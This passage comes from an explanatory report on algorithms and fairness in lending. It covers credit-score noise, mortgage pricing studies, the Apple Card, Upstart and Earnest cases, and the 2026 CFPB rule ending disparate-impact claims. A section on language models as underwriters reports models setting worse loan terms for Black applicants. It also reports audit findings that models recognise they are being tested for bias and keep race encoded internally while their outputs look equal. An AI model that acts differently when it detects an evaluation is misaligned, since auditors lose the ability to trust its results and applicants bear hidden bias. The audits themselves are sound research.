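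The method first predicts the profit from each customer, which is the total repaid minus the total borrowed. It then predicts the welfare effect of a loan, which is the difference in subjective well-being between getting the loan and not getting it. Nobody can observe that difference for one person, so the method uses a random forest designed to estimate treatment effects. The forest groups people with similar credit scores and compares those who were approved with those who were not.

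The rule for combining the two predictions comes from *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020). If P is the predicted profit and W the predicted welfare effect, both on comparable scales, the lender approves an applicant when

(1 − α)P + αW ≥ 0

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight welfare gets. At α = 0 the lender considers only profit, and at α = 1 it considers only welfare. The totals for three invented applicants show how the decision changes with the weight.

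| Applicant | P | W | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | +1.5 | −0.10, refuse | +0.06, approve | +0.70, approve |
| B | +1.0 | −1.5 | +1.00, approve | +0.75, approve | −0.25, refuse |
| C | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.00, refuse | −0.85, refuse | −0.25, refuse |

A small weight on welfare changes the decision only for applicants like A, on whom the lender roughly breaks even, so approving them costs the lender very little. In the Nigerian data, setting α at 0.1 reduced estimated profit by 0.1% and raised predicted welfare by 11%. Giving up 1% of profit raised predicted welfare by about 61%. With equal weights (α = 0.5), profit was 27% lower than at α = 0.1.

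The paper is convincing that a lender can do some good near its break-even threshold while giving up little profit, but its 11% figure is much less convincing. The figure rests on the model's own predictions of welfare, since no lender used the rule to make decisions and nobody surveyed the people it would have approved. It is also hard to interpret, because the model predicts that a lender who cares only about profit makes its average customer slightly worse off, so an 11% improvement could mean that the average customer still loses, but slightly less.

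Even that predicted loss is doubtful, because Branch approved nearly everyone above its threshold in both halves of the trial, leaving almost no high scorers without loans for comparison. The trial therefore gives some support for lending to more people just below the threshold, but hardly any for refusing profitable customers on the grounds that a loan would hurt them.

The estimate also measures welfare only by well-being after three months, and it leaves out the lender's fixed costs. If those were included, applicants who appear to break even would lose the lender money, and the true sacrifice would be larger than 0.1%. The model predicts welfare from the credit score alone, so it can't distinguish someone who needs medicine from someone with the same score who wants to gamble. A model that used more of the phone data might, but it would have to be trained on far more than 1,618 people.

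Innovations for Poverty Action suggests that people with a positive welfare score would also be more likely to repay. In the Nigerian estimates, the benefits are instead clearest among people with low credit scores, on whom the lender tends to lose money. Using welfare scores for more than the first few applicants near the threshold would therefore come at a real cost to the lender, and few lenders are likely to do so unprompted. According to the submission, a regulator could instead require lenders to disclose the predicted effects of their loans on customers.

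To make those predictions trustworthy, a lender would have to refuse a small random group of applicants it would normally approve, approve some it would normally refuse, and survey both groups for a year or more. Branch already runs randomized experiments as part of its ordinary business, so the main extra cost would be the surveys.

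## Machine learning in US mortgages: who gains from more accurate credit scores

Branch's credit score in Nigeria excluded some people who would have benefited from a loan despite being poor risks for the lender. Researchers have also studied what happens in the US mortgage market when lenders predict repayment more accurately. A more accurate model lowers the price of credit for people who are safer than the old model predicted and raises it for people who are riskier. The racial mix of these two groups may differ.

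### A more flexible model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared how well a logistic regression and a random forest predicted default on millions of US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013. Neither model used the borrower's race as an input. The random forest was slightly better, with an AUC of about 0.86 against 0.85 for the logistic regression.

In a simulated competitive market, each lender charged the interest rate at which it expected to break even and refused anyone for whom no such rate existed. Switching to the random forest meant that slightly more people got loans, while approval gaps between racial groups barely moved. Interest rates changed more. Rates varied more within each group, and the gap between groups widened because Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the new model.

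A model that isn't given applicants' race can do this by drawing finer distinctions. Suppose 300 applicants have credit scores between 600 and 660, and a crude model estimates a 6% risk of default for all of them. A more flexible model estimates 9% for those below 630 and 3% for those above it.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 200 | 100 |
| Predicted risk rises to 9% | 80 | 70 |
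| Predicted risk falls to 3% | 120 | 30 |
| Average predicted risk | 5.4% | 7.2% |

Most of the white applicants gain and most of the Black applicants lose, although the model treats everyone with the same score alike.

A flexible model could also infer a borrower's race from a combination of facts, such as income, loan size and location, and use that. Fuster and colleagues call this triangulation. To measure it, they added race to the logistic regression. If the random forest's advantage came from inferring race, this addition should have produced most of the same gain in accuracy, but it produced less than a tenth. Most of the change therefore came from flexibility and would remain under a ban on inferring race.

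The simulation uses data only on loans that lenders approved, so the selective labels problem applies, and it assumes a break-even rate that real lenders don't always charge. It is debatable whether the borrowers who lose are being wronged, since in the example, people below 630 had been paying too little for their risk, at the expense of people above it. But they are still worse off, and a higher monthly payment makes default more likely.

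### Thin files and noisy scores

Fuster and colleagues changed the model but used the same data, whereas Blattner and Nelson (2021) argue in *How Costly is Noise?* that the data are the bigger problem. They linked credit reports on 50 million Americans to property records and found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, with an AUC 7% to 9% lower than for other applicants.

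A large part of the reason is thin files. Someone who has had one credit card for two years gives a scoring model much less to go on than someone with a mortgage, a car loan and twenty years of payments. A sensible lender puts less weight on a noisy score and more on what it knows about applicants in general:

estimated risk = w × (risk suggested by the score) + (1 − w) × (average risk)

Here w = V/(V + N), where V is the variance of true risk among applicants and N is the variance of the noise in the score. Two hypothetical applicants each have a true default risk of 2%, and both their scores happen to be right. The average risk is 8%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lender approves anyone whose risk it estimates at below 4%.

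| | Long record | Sparse record |
|---|---|---|
| Risk suggested by the score | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 1 point | 2.2 points |
| Weight on the score (w) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Lender's estimate | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse |

The lender refuses the second applicant because the sparse record pulls the estimate towards the average. The amount of noise in this example is invented, but the ratio comes from Blattner and Nelson, who estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores.

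Noise in credit scores helps some risky borrowers. If the scores of the applicant with a long credit record and the one with a sparse record had both suggested a risk of 14%, the lender would have estimated 13.4% for the first and 11.9% for the second. With better data, lenders would therefore deny some risky borrowers with sparse records a loan or charge them a higher rate, while safe borrowers with sparse records would gain.

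Blattner and Nelson dealt with the selective labels problem in two ways. They checked whether people refused a mortgage later defaulted on other debts, such as a car loan. They also used the fact that banks lend more freely just before regulators examine how well the banks serve their local communities. The extra borrowers approved then are the marginal ones. The bank's screening is informative if these borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, and close to useless if they default about as often.

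They then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for everyone, while real differences in default risk and everything else stayed the same. The gap in approval rates shrank by up to half. Nearly half of the rise in approvals for minority applicants came from lenders no longer rejecting people it made sense to lend to. This estimate depends on a simplified model of lenders that leaves out interest rates, so it is less certain than the finding that the scores are noisier.

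Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap in accuracy between groups by training a separate model for each group, and by giving disadvantaged groups more influence on a shared model. Even machine-learning models using hundreds of facts from the credit reports left the gap almost unchanged. Sparse histories, past defaults and a lack of variety in accounts explained about half of the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded defaults.

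A fairness constraint has the same limitation. The lender in the example could raise its threshold for thin files to 4.2%, and the safe applicant would get a loan, but so would everyone else with the same estimate, including people whose true risk is far higher. The constraint changes how many people with thin files get loans, but the lender still can't tell which of them are safe. To do that, it needs new information, such as rent payments or bank transactions. In South America, phone records helped to score customers with thin files. Without new information, the problem tends to persist, because a person refused credit today has less of a record to show the next lender.

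The rules for government-backed mortgages affect which information counts in credit scoring. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy mortgages from lenders, long required an old version of the FICO score. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), said lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead, but would still need reports from all three national credit bureaus. VantageScore 4.0 can count rent payments that appear in a credit report. Judging by Blattner and Nelson's evidence, this should help people with thin files more than any improvement in the formula would, but only if their landlords report the payments.

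American Banker's *Pulte's FHFA to ease credit data rule for Fannie, Freddie* reported on 2 October 2026 that the FHFA planned to loosen a requirement on credit data and might announce the change on 12 October. If the change lets lenders use fewer credit reports, mortgages could become a little cheaper to arrange. But some creditors report to only one or two bureaus, so lenders could miss part of an already thin credit record.

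### What it costs to reduce the disparity

A lender that wants to narrow the gap in approvals with the data it has can change how it trains its model, usually with some loss of accuracy. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) measured this loss on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. The study compared a disadvantaged ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup with other applicants, mainly using the disparate-impact ratio, which is the subgroup's approval rate divided by the other applicants' rate. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if the lender approved 60% of other applicants.

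| Model | AUC | Disparate-impact ratio | Subgroup approved, if others are at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 | 35% |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 | 50% |

None of the models used sensitive attributes to score applicants. The more powerful model was more accurate and gave more unequal results, as in the American mortgage simulation.

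Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when the second is right. Here it removed most of the disparity and still predicted better than plain logistic regression. Reweighing, a simpler technique that gives some past cases more influence in training, raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced the AUC by only 0.011. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

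That conclusion is fair for this lender, but AUC doesn't measure how many of the extra loans would end in default, which hurts the borrower too. The conclusion is also consistent with Blattner and Nelson's finding that reweighting barely helped, because they tried to make predictions equally accurate for each group, while Alcarva tried to make approval rates more equal. A lender can make approval rates more equal without making its predictions equally accurate, by approving more people from a group whose members it still can't tell apart.

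A lending model's errors sometimes benefit the group that critics expect it to harm. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform. Loans to Black borrowers and to men were less profitable than loans to others. The platform's model had underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women, much as COMPAS overstated women's risk of reoffending in Florida.

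Adding race and gender to the model would correct both errors, giving women better terms and Black borrowers worse ones. A lender therefore has to choose between applying the same formula to everyone and making the score mean the same thing for every group. Fair lending law makes that choice harder because it generally keeps race and gender out of the formula. Adding race can correct the average estimate for a group, but it does little about thin files. Blattner and Nelson found that it adds little precision, because it doesn't help a lender distinguish a safe Black applicant from a risky one.

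### Automated lenders and human prejudice

An imperfect model may still improve on a prejudiced loan officer, but by how much depends on how much officers discriminate now. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential data that include recommendations from the government's automated underwriting systems, which don't consider race. These systems approved minority applicants less often than white ones, and differences in credit scores, debt and other recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals. Removing prejudice from mortgage approvals would therefore close only a small part of that gap, at least among people who apply.

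Differences in interest rates are harder to justify when the lender bears no credit risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cover the loss if a borrower defaults on a loan they have bought, and charge the lender a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers with the same fee pose the same credit risk to the lender, so any difference in their interest rates must come from something other than credit risk. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used this to show that Black and Latino borrowers paid more than white borrowers of equal risk, and estimated the total cost at over $450 million a year.

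Online lenders did only somewhat better. On loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the racial gaps in their interest rates were similar to those of other lenders, but on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration the gaps were smaller. An earlier version of the study, from 2019, found that online lenders' price gaps were about 40% smaller and that these lenders did not discriminate in deciding whom to reject. Even without prejudice, an algorithm can learn which borrowers are unlikely to shop around and charge them more. There was a similar worry about the lender in Malawi, whose most profitable customers were those who paid late.

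*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports a similar pattern in different data. Minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same bank and loan officer, while differences in cost were close to zero. Where lenders used automated underwriting, the gap in access was smaller and the gap in cost slightly larger. These are correlations, and lenders that automate may differ in other ways. Still, two studies of actual lending and one simulation all suggest that automation reduces gaps in access more than gaps in price.

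The best evidence of a benefit comes from business loans. During the pandemic, the US government's Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed loans made by private lenders, who faced no credit risk but chose which firms to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that automated online lenders made more than half of the loans to Black-owned firms but less than a fifth of all loans. Black-owned firms relied on these lenders more in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose.

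Prejudice was only part of the explanation. Automation also made small loans worth processing and let banks serve firms far from their branches. Because the government bore the losses, lenders didn't need to predict default. The study is good evidence for automating the paperwork, but it can't show that a risk score would have treated Black-owned firms equally well.

### Language models as underwriters

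Lenders have started to experiment with large language models, which are trained on general text and not specifically to predict default. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, tested how such models respond to an applicant's race. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining a label of Black or white with a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Versions of an application with the same credit score differed only in the race label, so any difference between their recommendations had to come from race.

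GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and it suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was as large as the effect of a 120-point drop in a white applicant's credit score. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. A Black applicant with a credit score of 654 would pay about $35,700 more in interest on an average loan over 30 years. All eight models tested suggested higher rates for Black applicants, and most also recommended fewer approvals. When names rather than labels indicated race, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 percentage points in interest rates.

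The model recommended higher rates for Black borrowers when given their race, even after adjustment for credit quality. Risk could not justify this difference, since Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of real loans fell behind on payments about equally often.

Bowen and colleagues then told the model to use no bias in making its decision. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest gap fell by about 60%, to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair lending laws worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

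These models date from April 2024 or earlier. A year later, *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) still found that several open-source models were less likely to approve minority applicants or offered them worse terms. Its remedy reduced the average gap between Black and white applicants by only about a third. Audits from 2026 mostly find no gap, or a small one favoring minority applicants.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name sounded Black or white. The models approved both groups at the same rate. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) also used names to signal race, testing five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on lending, hiring and medical triage. No racial difference in any of the three areas remained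 statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In lending, though, the test of side-by-side rankings was too imprecise to rule out a modest penalty.

When audits state race outright, current models tend to favour minority applicants. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 models to rate applications for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100, with identical finances. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white applicants, and applicants with a degree scored 1.54 points higher than those without. Claude Sonnet 5, however, rated Black applicants lower. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found a preference for minority loan applicants in two models, including the older Claude Sonnet 4. Neither model mentioned race as a reason for its decisions.

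A difference of one point in 100 would affect only applicants close to the threshold, so it is much less worrying than the gap in 2024, but it is still unequal treatment of people with the same finances. The direction of the difference has also changed between generations of models, and even between two versions of Claude, though the tests differed, so a lender that checked one version would know little about the next.

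Good results in an audit may also fail to carry over to real work. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request had been for; 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Tripathy and Buckmann found that, although the decisions were equal, the models' internal representations of the Black-named and white-named applications grew further apart from layer to layer. Artificially strengthening that difference reversed many decisions. The models evidently encoded the signal in the names even though it did not affect the outcome, which is weaker protection than not having the information at all.

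Lenders have little reason to replace credit scores with language models. Tripathy and Buckmann note that language models usually predict default less well than established methods when the data are a table of numbers. They are more useful for extracting facts from documents, which might help people with little credit history if a model can find years of rent payments in their bank statements.

But reading documents creates new opportunities for bias. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, checked how seven models classified bank transfers that differed only in the sender's name. The models labelled 15.7% of transfers from people with English names as foreign, compared with 52.9% for Arabic, Hindi and Chinese names, even when these were written in Latin letters. An applicant whose relatives helped with the deposit could face extra questions and delays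 because of the relatives' names. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulated underwriting by teams of AI agents and found that minority applicants faced up to 3.2 percentage points more investigation, including in set-ups where they were approved slightly more often.

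## Apple Card, Upstart and Earnest: testing lenders for discrimination

American lenders may not use race or sex to decide who gets credit. But as the mortgage studies showed, a model that isn't given applicants' race can still reject one group more often than another. For decades federal regulators treated such a gap as unlawful "disparate impact" if the lender could not justify it.

Three investigations into lending discrimination had different outcomes. New York's financial regulator cleared the Apple Card. An outside monitor found a racial gap at Upstart, but the company did not accept the monitor's main proposed remedy. Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

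### From approval rates to a better model

*Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the fullest public account of a disparate-impact test. It is the last of four reports by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax on Upstart, an online lending platform.

Lenders outside the mortgage market generally don't record race, so the tester starts by estimating each applicant's racial group. A common method combines surname and address, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, has used it in its examinations. Suppose that half the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and that the applicant's neighbourhood is home to three in every 100,000 Black Americans and one in every 100,000 white Americans. The odds that the applicant is Black are then (0.5 × 3) to (0.5 × 1), or three to one,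 so the tester can count this person as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a white one.

These guesses are rough. The estimates for American Indian and multiracial applicants were so unreliable that Relman Colfax did not test for gaps affecting them, and its tests would have missed any unfairness to those groups.

Next comes a comparison of approval rates, here for an invented lender.

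| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 400 |
| Approved | 500 | 168 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 42% |

The approval ratio, which lawyers call the adverse impact ratio, is 42/50, or 0.84. Employment regulators have long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb, and this lender would pass. Relman Colfax used 0.90, so it would investigate this lender further. The lender would have to approve 180 Black applicants to reach 0.90, 12 more than it did. The tester also checks whether the gap could be due to chance. That is unlikely here (p is about 0.007), but a gap of the same size among a tenth as many applicants could easily be due to chance.

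A low ratio doesn't prove the lender broke the law. Relman Colfax says credit models often have a significant gap for at least one group. A lender can justify the gap by showing that the model serves a legitimate business need, and predicting default accurately would probably qualify.

Even a justified model can be unlawful if a different one would meet the same need with a smaller gap between groups. To find one, a developer trains many versions with different settings and combinations of variables, then compares their accuracy and approval ratios. If two variables carry much the same information about repayment but one differs more between groups, the developer can drop that one with little loss of accuracy. Relman Colfax would reject an alternative that created a significant new gap for another group or was noticeably less accurate for that group than the original model.

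In court, the person suing first has to prove the gap. The lender then has to justify it, after which the person suing has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

### Apple Card: equal files, equal treatment

Apple launched its credit card in August 2019, with Goldman Sachs making the lending decisions. That November a tech entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. A co-founder of Apple said much the same had happened to him and his wife. Within days Goldman Sachs reviewed the files and raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

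For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and ran a regression on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact. For each person who complained to the department, Goldman Sachs could identify lawful reasons for the decision, such as debts, income or missed payments.

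Many of the couples assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same limit, but lenders score individuals, and the spouses usually had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one spouse had several credit cards and the other had just one. The Apple Card also didn't allow a cardholder to add a spouse as an authorized user, so anyone who wanted to use it had to qualify alone.

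The department's finding addresses a narrower question than the approval ratio does. Another hypothetical lender approves 80% of applicants with long credit records and 40% of those with short ones, regardless of sex.

| | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Long record | 56 of 70 | 40 of 50 |
| Short record | 12 of 30 | 20 of 50 |
| All applicants | 68 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The unadjusted approval ratio is 60/68, or 0.88, which is low enough for Relman Colfax to start looking for a better model. A regression that adjusts for the length of the credit record finds no gap, which shows that the lender treats equal files equally. But the regression can't show whether the lender should give the length of the record so much weight, and short records are more common among people whose mortgage and credit cards are in their partner's name.

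In its account of the test, the department does not report overall approval rates for women and men, describe any search for an alternative model, or say whether women repaid more reliably than men with similar files. The audit of personal loans described earlier found that women did so at another lender, whose model had therefore overestimated their risk. There is good evidence, then, that Goldman Sachs did not hold women to a stricter standard, but much weaker evidence that no fairer standard was available.

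The department did criticize the card's lack of transparency. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result, and federal law required lenders to give reasons only when they refused credit, not when they set a low limit. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal. Goldman Sachs dropped that rule after the complaints, which suggested to the department that the bank could have reviewed decisions sooner.

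The companies later published more about how they set credit terms. They also started a programme that gives some refused applicants steps to follow, such as paying down debt, and approves those who complete them. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received a card. The programme probably helped refused applicants more than the finding on discrimination did, though there was no comparison group to show how many would have qualified anyway.

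### Upstart: a dispute about accuracy

Upstart scores applicants for consumer loans using machine learning and alternative data, including their education. In 2019, it reported to the CFPB that its model approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model would, at average interest rates 16% lower. Upstart supplied the comparison itself, and the conventional model was hypothetical.

A gain like this can leave the relative gap between groups unchanged. If the conventional model approved 40% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, a 27% increase for both would bring the rates to 51% and 38%. More people in each group would get loans, but the Black approval rate would still be 0.75 times the white rate.

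In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published loan quotes it had obtained from Upstart for invented applicants who were alike except for where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's conclusions. Matching applicants this way is a good way to show that the college affected the price, but quotes for a few invented applicants can't show how Black borrowers fared overall.

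Later that year Upstart, the advocates and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, agreed that Relman Colfax would examine the model itself. Upstart had already switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income, with an adjustment for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same racial group.

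Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its group, so the model treats it like one of the other colleges whose graduates earn $55,000. This removes the average penalty for attending a minority-serving college, but a college where 70% of students are Black gets no adjustment.

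The monitor found no evidence that any single variable was a proxy for race, national origin or sex. It could not rule out that the model combined several harmless-looking variables into such a proxy. Differences in interest rates were below its threshold for concern.

Black applicants did, however, have significantly lower approval rates than white applicants. Relman Colfax explained in its second report that this comparison did not adjust for creditworthiness. It therefore measured something different from the Apple Card investigation, and the two results don't conflict. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

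Relman Colfax also found an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap. Upstart had already updated its own model by then, so the monitor instead recommended a general rule for choosing future models. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should give up to narrow a gap.

| | Current model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Measured accuracy | 80.0 | 79.5 |
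| Plausible range | 78.5 to 81.5 | 78.0 to 81.0 |
| Approval ratio | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Relman Colfax would recommend the alternative, because 79.5 lies well within the current model's plausible range. Upstart would compare the two models directly. Both score the same applicants, so an unusually easy or difficult sample affects them alike, which makes the difference between them much more certain than either figure. That difference might be 0.5 points, with a range of 0.2 to 0.8. The alternative would then be slightly but definitely worse, so Upstart would keep its current model.

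Upstart's method is better for detecting a fall in accuracy, but a real fall can be too small to matter. Developers normally train the current model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure, so nearly any alternative will look a little worse. Relman Colfax warns that a lender with such a strict standard would rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing".

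The monitor's own rule also has a weakness, because such ranges usually narrow as test data grows. The rule would therefore allow a large loss of accuracy in a small test but almost none in a huge one. A better standard, which Relman Colfax has seen at other lenders, is the decline in performance that a lender already tolerates before it rebuilds an ageing model. If that is 5%, the lender can hardly call the same decline unacceptable when accepting it would reduce a racial gap.

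Upstart replied that, unlike other lenders, it depends on capital from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Upstart's *No-Action Letter Application* (2020) describes how its partner banks can keep the loans or pass them to institutional investors. This is a fair commercial point but a much weaker argument on behalf of borrowers. The model predicts default and also early repayment, which costs investors interest but seldom hurts the borrower. Relman Colfax found that an alternative would be almost indistinguishable from the current model at predicting default alone, which matters most to someone who might take on a loan they can't repay.

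Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold. It also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing, the technique that narrowed the approval gap at the southern European lender. Citing the method's operating costs, Upstart planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart says its approach can substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this before its work ended in March 2024.

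### Earnest: a lender that did not test

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced its settlement with Earnest, which mainly makes and refinances student loans. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, all of which Earnest denies.

The main variable at issue was the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest used it to score refinancing applicants. An applicant who had never missed a payment could therefore lose points because other people from the same college had defaulted. According to the attorney general, using the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants and led to unequal approval rates and loan terms.

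Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green-card holders, before assessing whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this rule risked discrimination by national origin.

Human judgment was also part of the problem. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override its model without written rules on when to do so, and some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results. An underwriter might offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest allegedly designed a later model at least partly to reproduce decisions from this period. In the New York bail study, a model trained to imitate judges outperformed them because it removed their inconsistencies, but a model that imitates underwriters would still reproduce any preference most of them share.

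The attorney general's broadest complaint was that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest's policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one.

Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and school rankings, end the green-card rule and never ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. It must test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as an update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep an inventory of its models, keep records of each decision for four years and report to the attorney general. The attorney general decides how to spend the $2.5 million, so the people Earnest refused may not receive any of it.

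No court tested the allegations, and the settlement document gives no approval rates, so the size of the harm is unknown. Earnest must test its models and bring them into compliance with fair lending law, but the settlement doesn't specify how much accuracy it must give up to narrow a gap, the question on which Upstart and its monitor disagreed. The ban on two variables is easier to enforce, but it may achieve little if other facts in the file contain the same information, so the annual tests are probably the more valuable remedy.

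### The federal reversal of 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in every kind of lending. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April and effective from 21 July, amended the regulation to state that the Act does not provide for an effects test. A lender can still break the rule by using a neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected characteristic, if it designed or applied the criterion intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis.

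The CFPB bases the change mainly on the wording of the Act. It calls matching the statute's language "paramount" and gives this priority over the interests of anyone who had relied on the old reading. The CFPB contrasts the Act with other anti-discrimination laws whose wording provides for disparate-impact claims, as WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* reports. It also points out that the Supreme Court has never held that every anti-discrimination law allows such claims, according to Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). The change follows an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop using disparate impact.

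The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers only statements and images, not practices such as where a lender places its branches. And it stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. Upstart had once proposed to its monitor a programme of this general kind, with lower rates for applicants from certain neighbourhoods, as another way to help underserved borrowers.

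The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

On 7 August the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can also bring cases under the Act, announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. It says it has no statutory authority to do so. It also argues that disparate-impact analysis would require it to examine outcomes by race, which it considers contrary to constitutional values, and that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". It will still pursue intentional discrimination. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC also reviewed its past settlements and loosened or otherwise changed the obligations in three of them.

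The FTC is right that testing for a racial gap requires looking at race, and that gaps are widespread. But a gap alone never established a violation, since the lender could justify it. The search for alternative models raises a harder question, because a developer who chooses between two models partly by their approval ratios has taken race into account, even though the chosen model applies one formula to everybody and doesn't use race as an input. People who regard that choice as discrimination will object to the whole procedure, however small the loss of accuracy.

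Two lawsuits seek to overturn the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, whose lawyers include Relman Colfax, filed the first in Washington in May 2026. The Alliance challenges the CFPB's reading of the Act and how the agency made the rule, including a comment period of only 32 days and a cost-benefit analysis that the Alliance calls inadequate. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They argue that all three changes abandon protections that have reduced discrimination since the 1970s, at a time when applicants of colour are still refused mortgages more often, even after adjustment for credit score and income.

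The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents the plaintiffs in Massachusetts alongside the Legal Defense Fund, makes the legal case for the effects test, or disparate impact, in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). Committee reports from both houses of Congress endorsed the test for credit in the 1970s. Congress then amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act several times without removing the test, and courts and administrations of both parties accepted it. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and NCLC argues that the Supreme Court read similar words in employment law to cover disparate impact.

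The history favours the plaintiffs more than the wording does. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015 partly because of that law's language about the consequences of an action, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no equally clear phrase. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so neither the CFPB's new interpretation nor its old one settles the matter.

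### What states can still enforce

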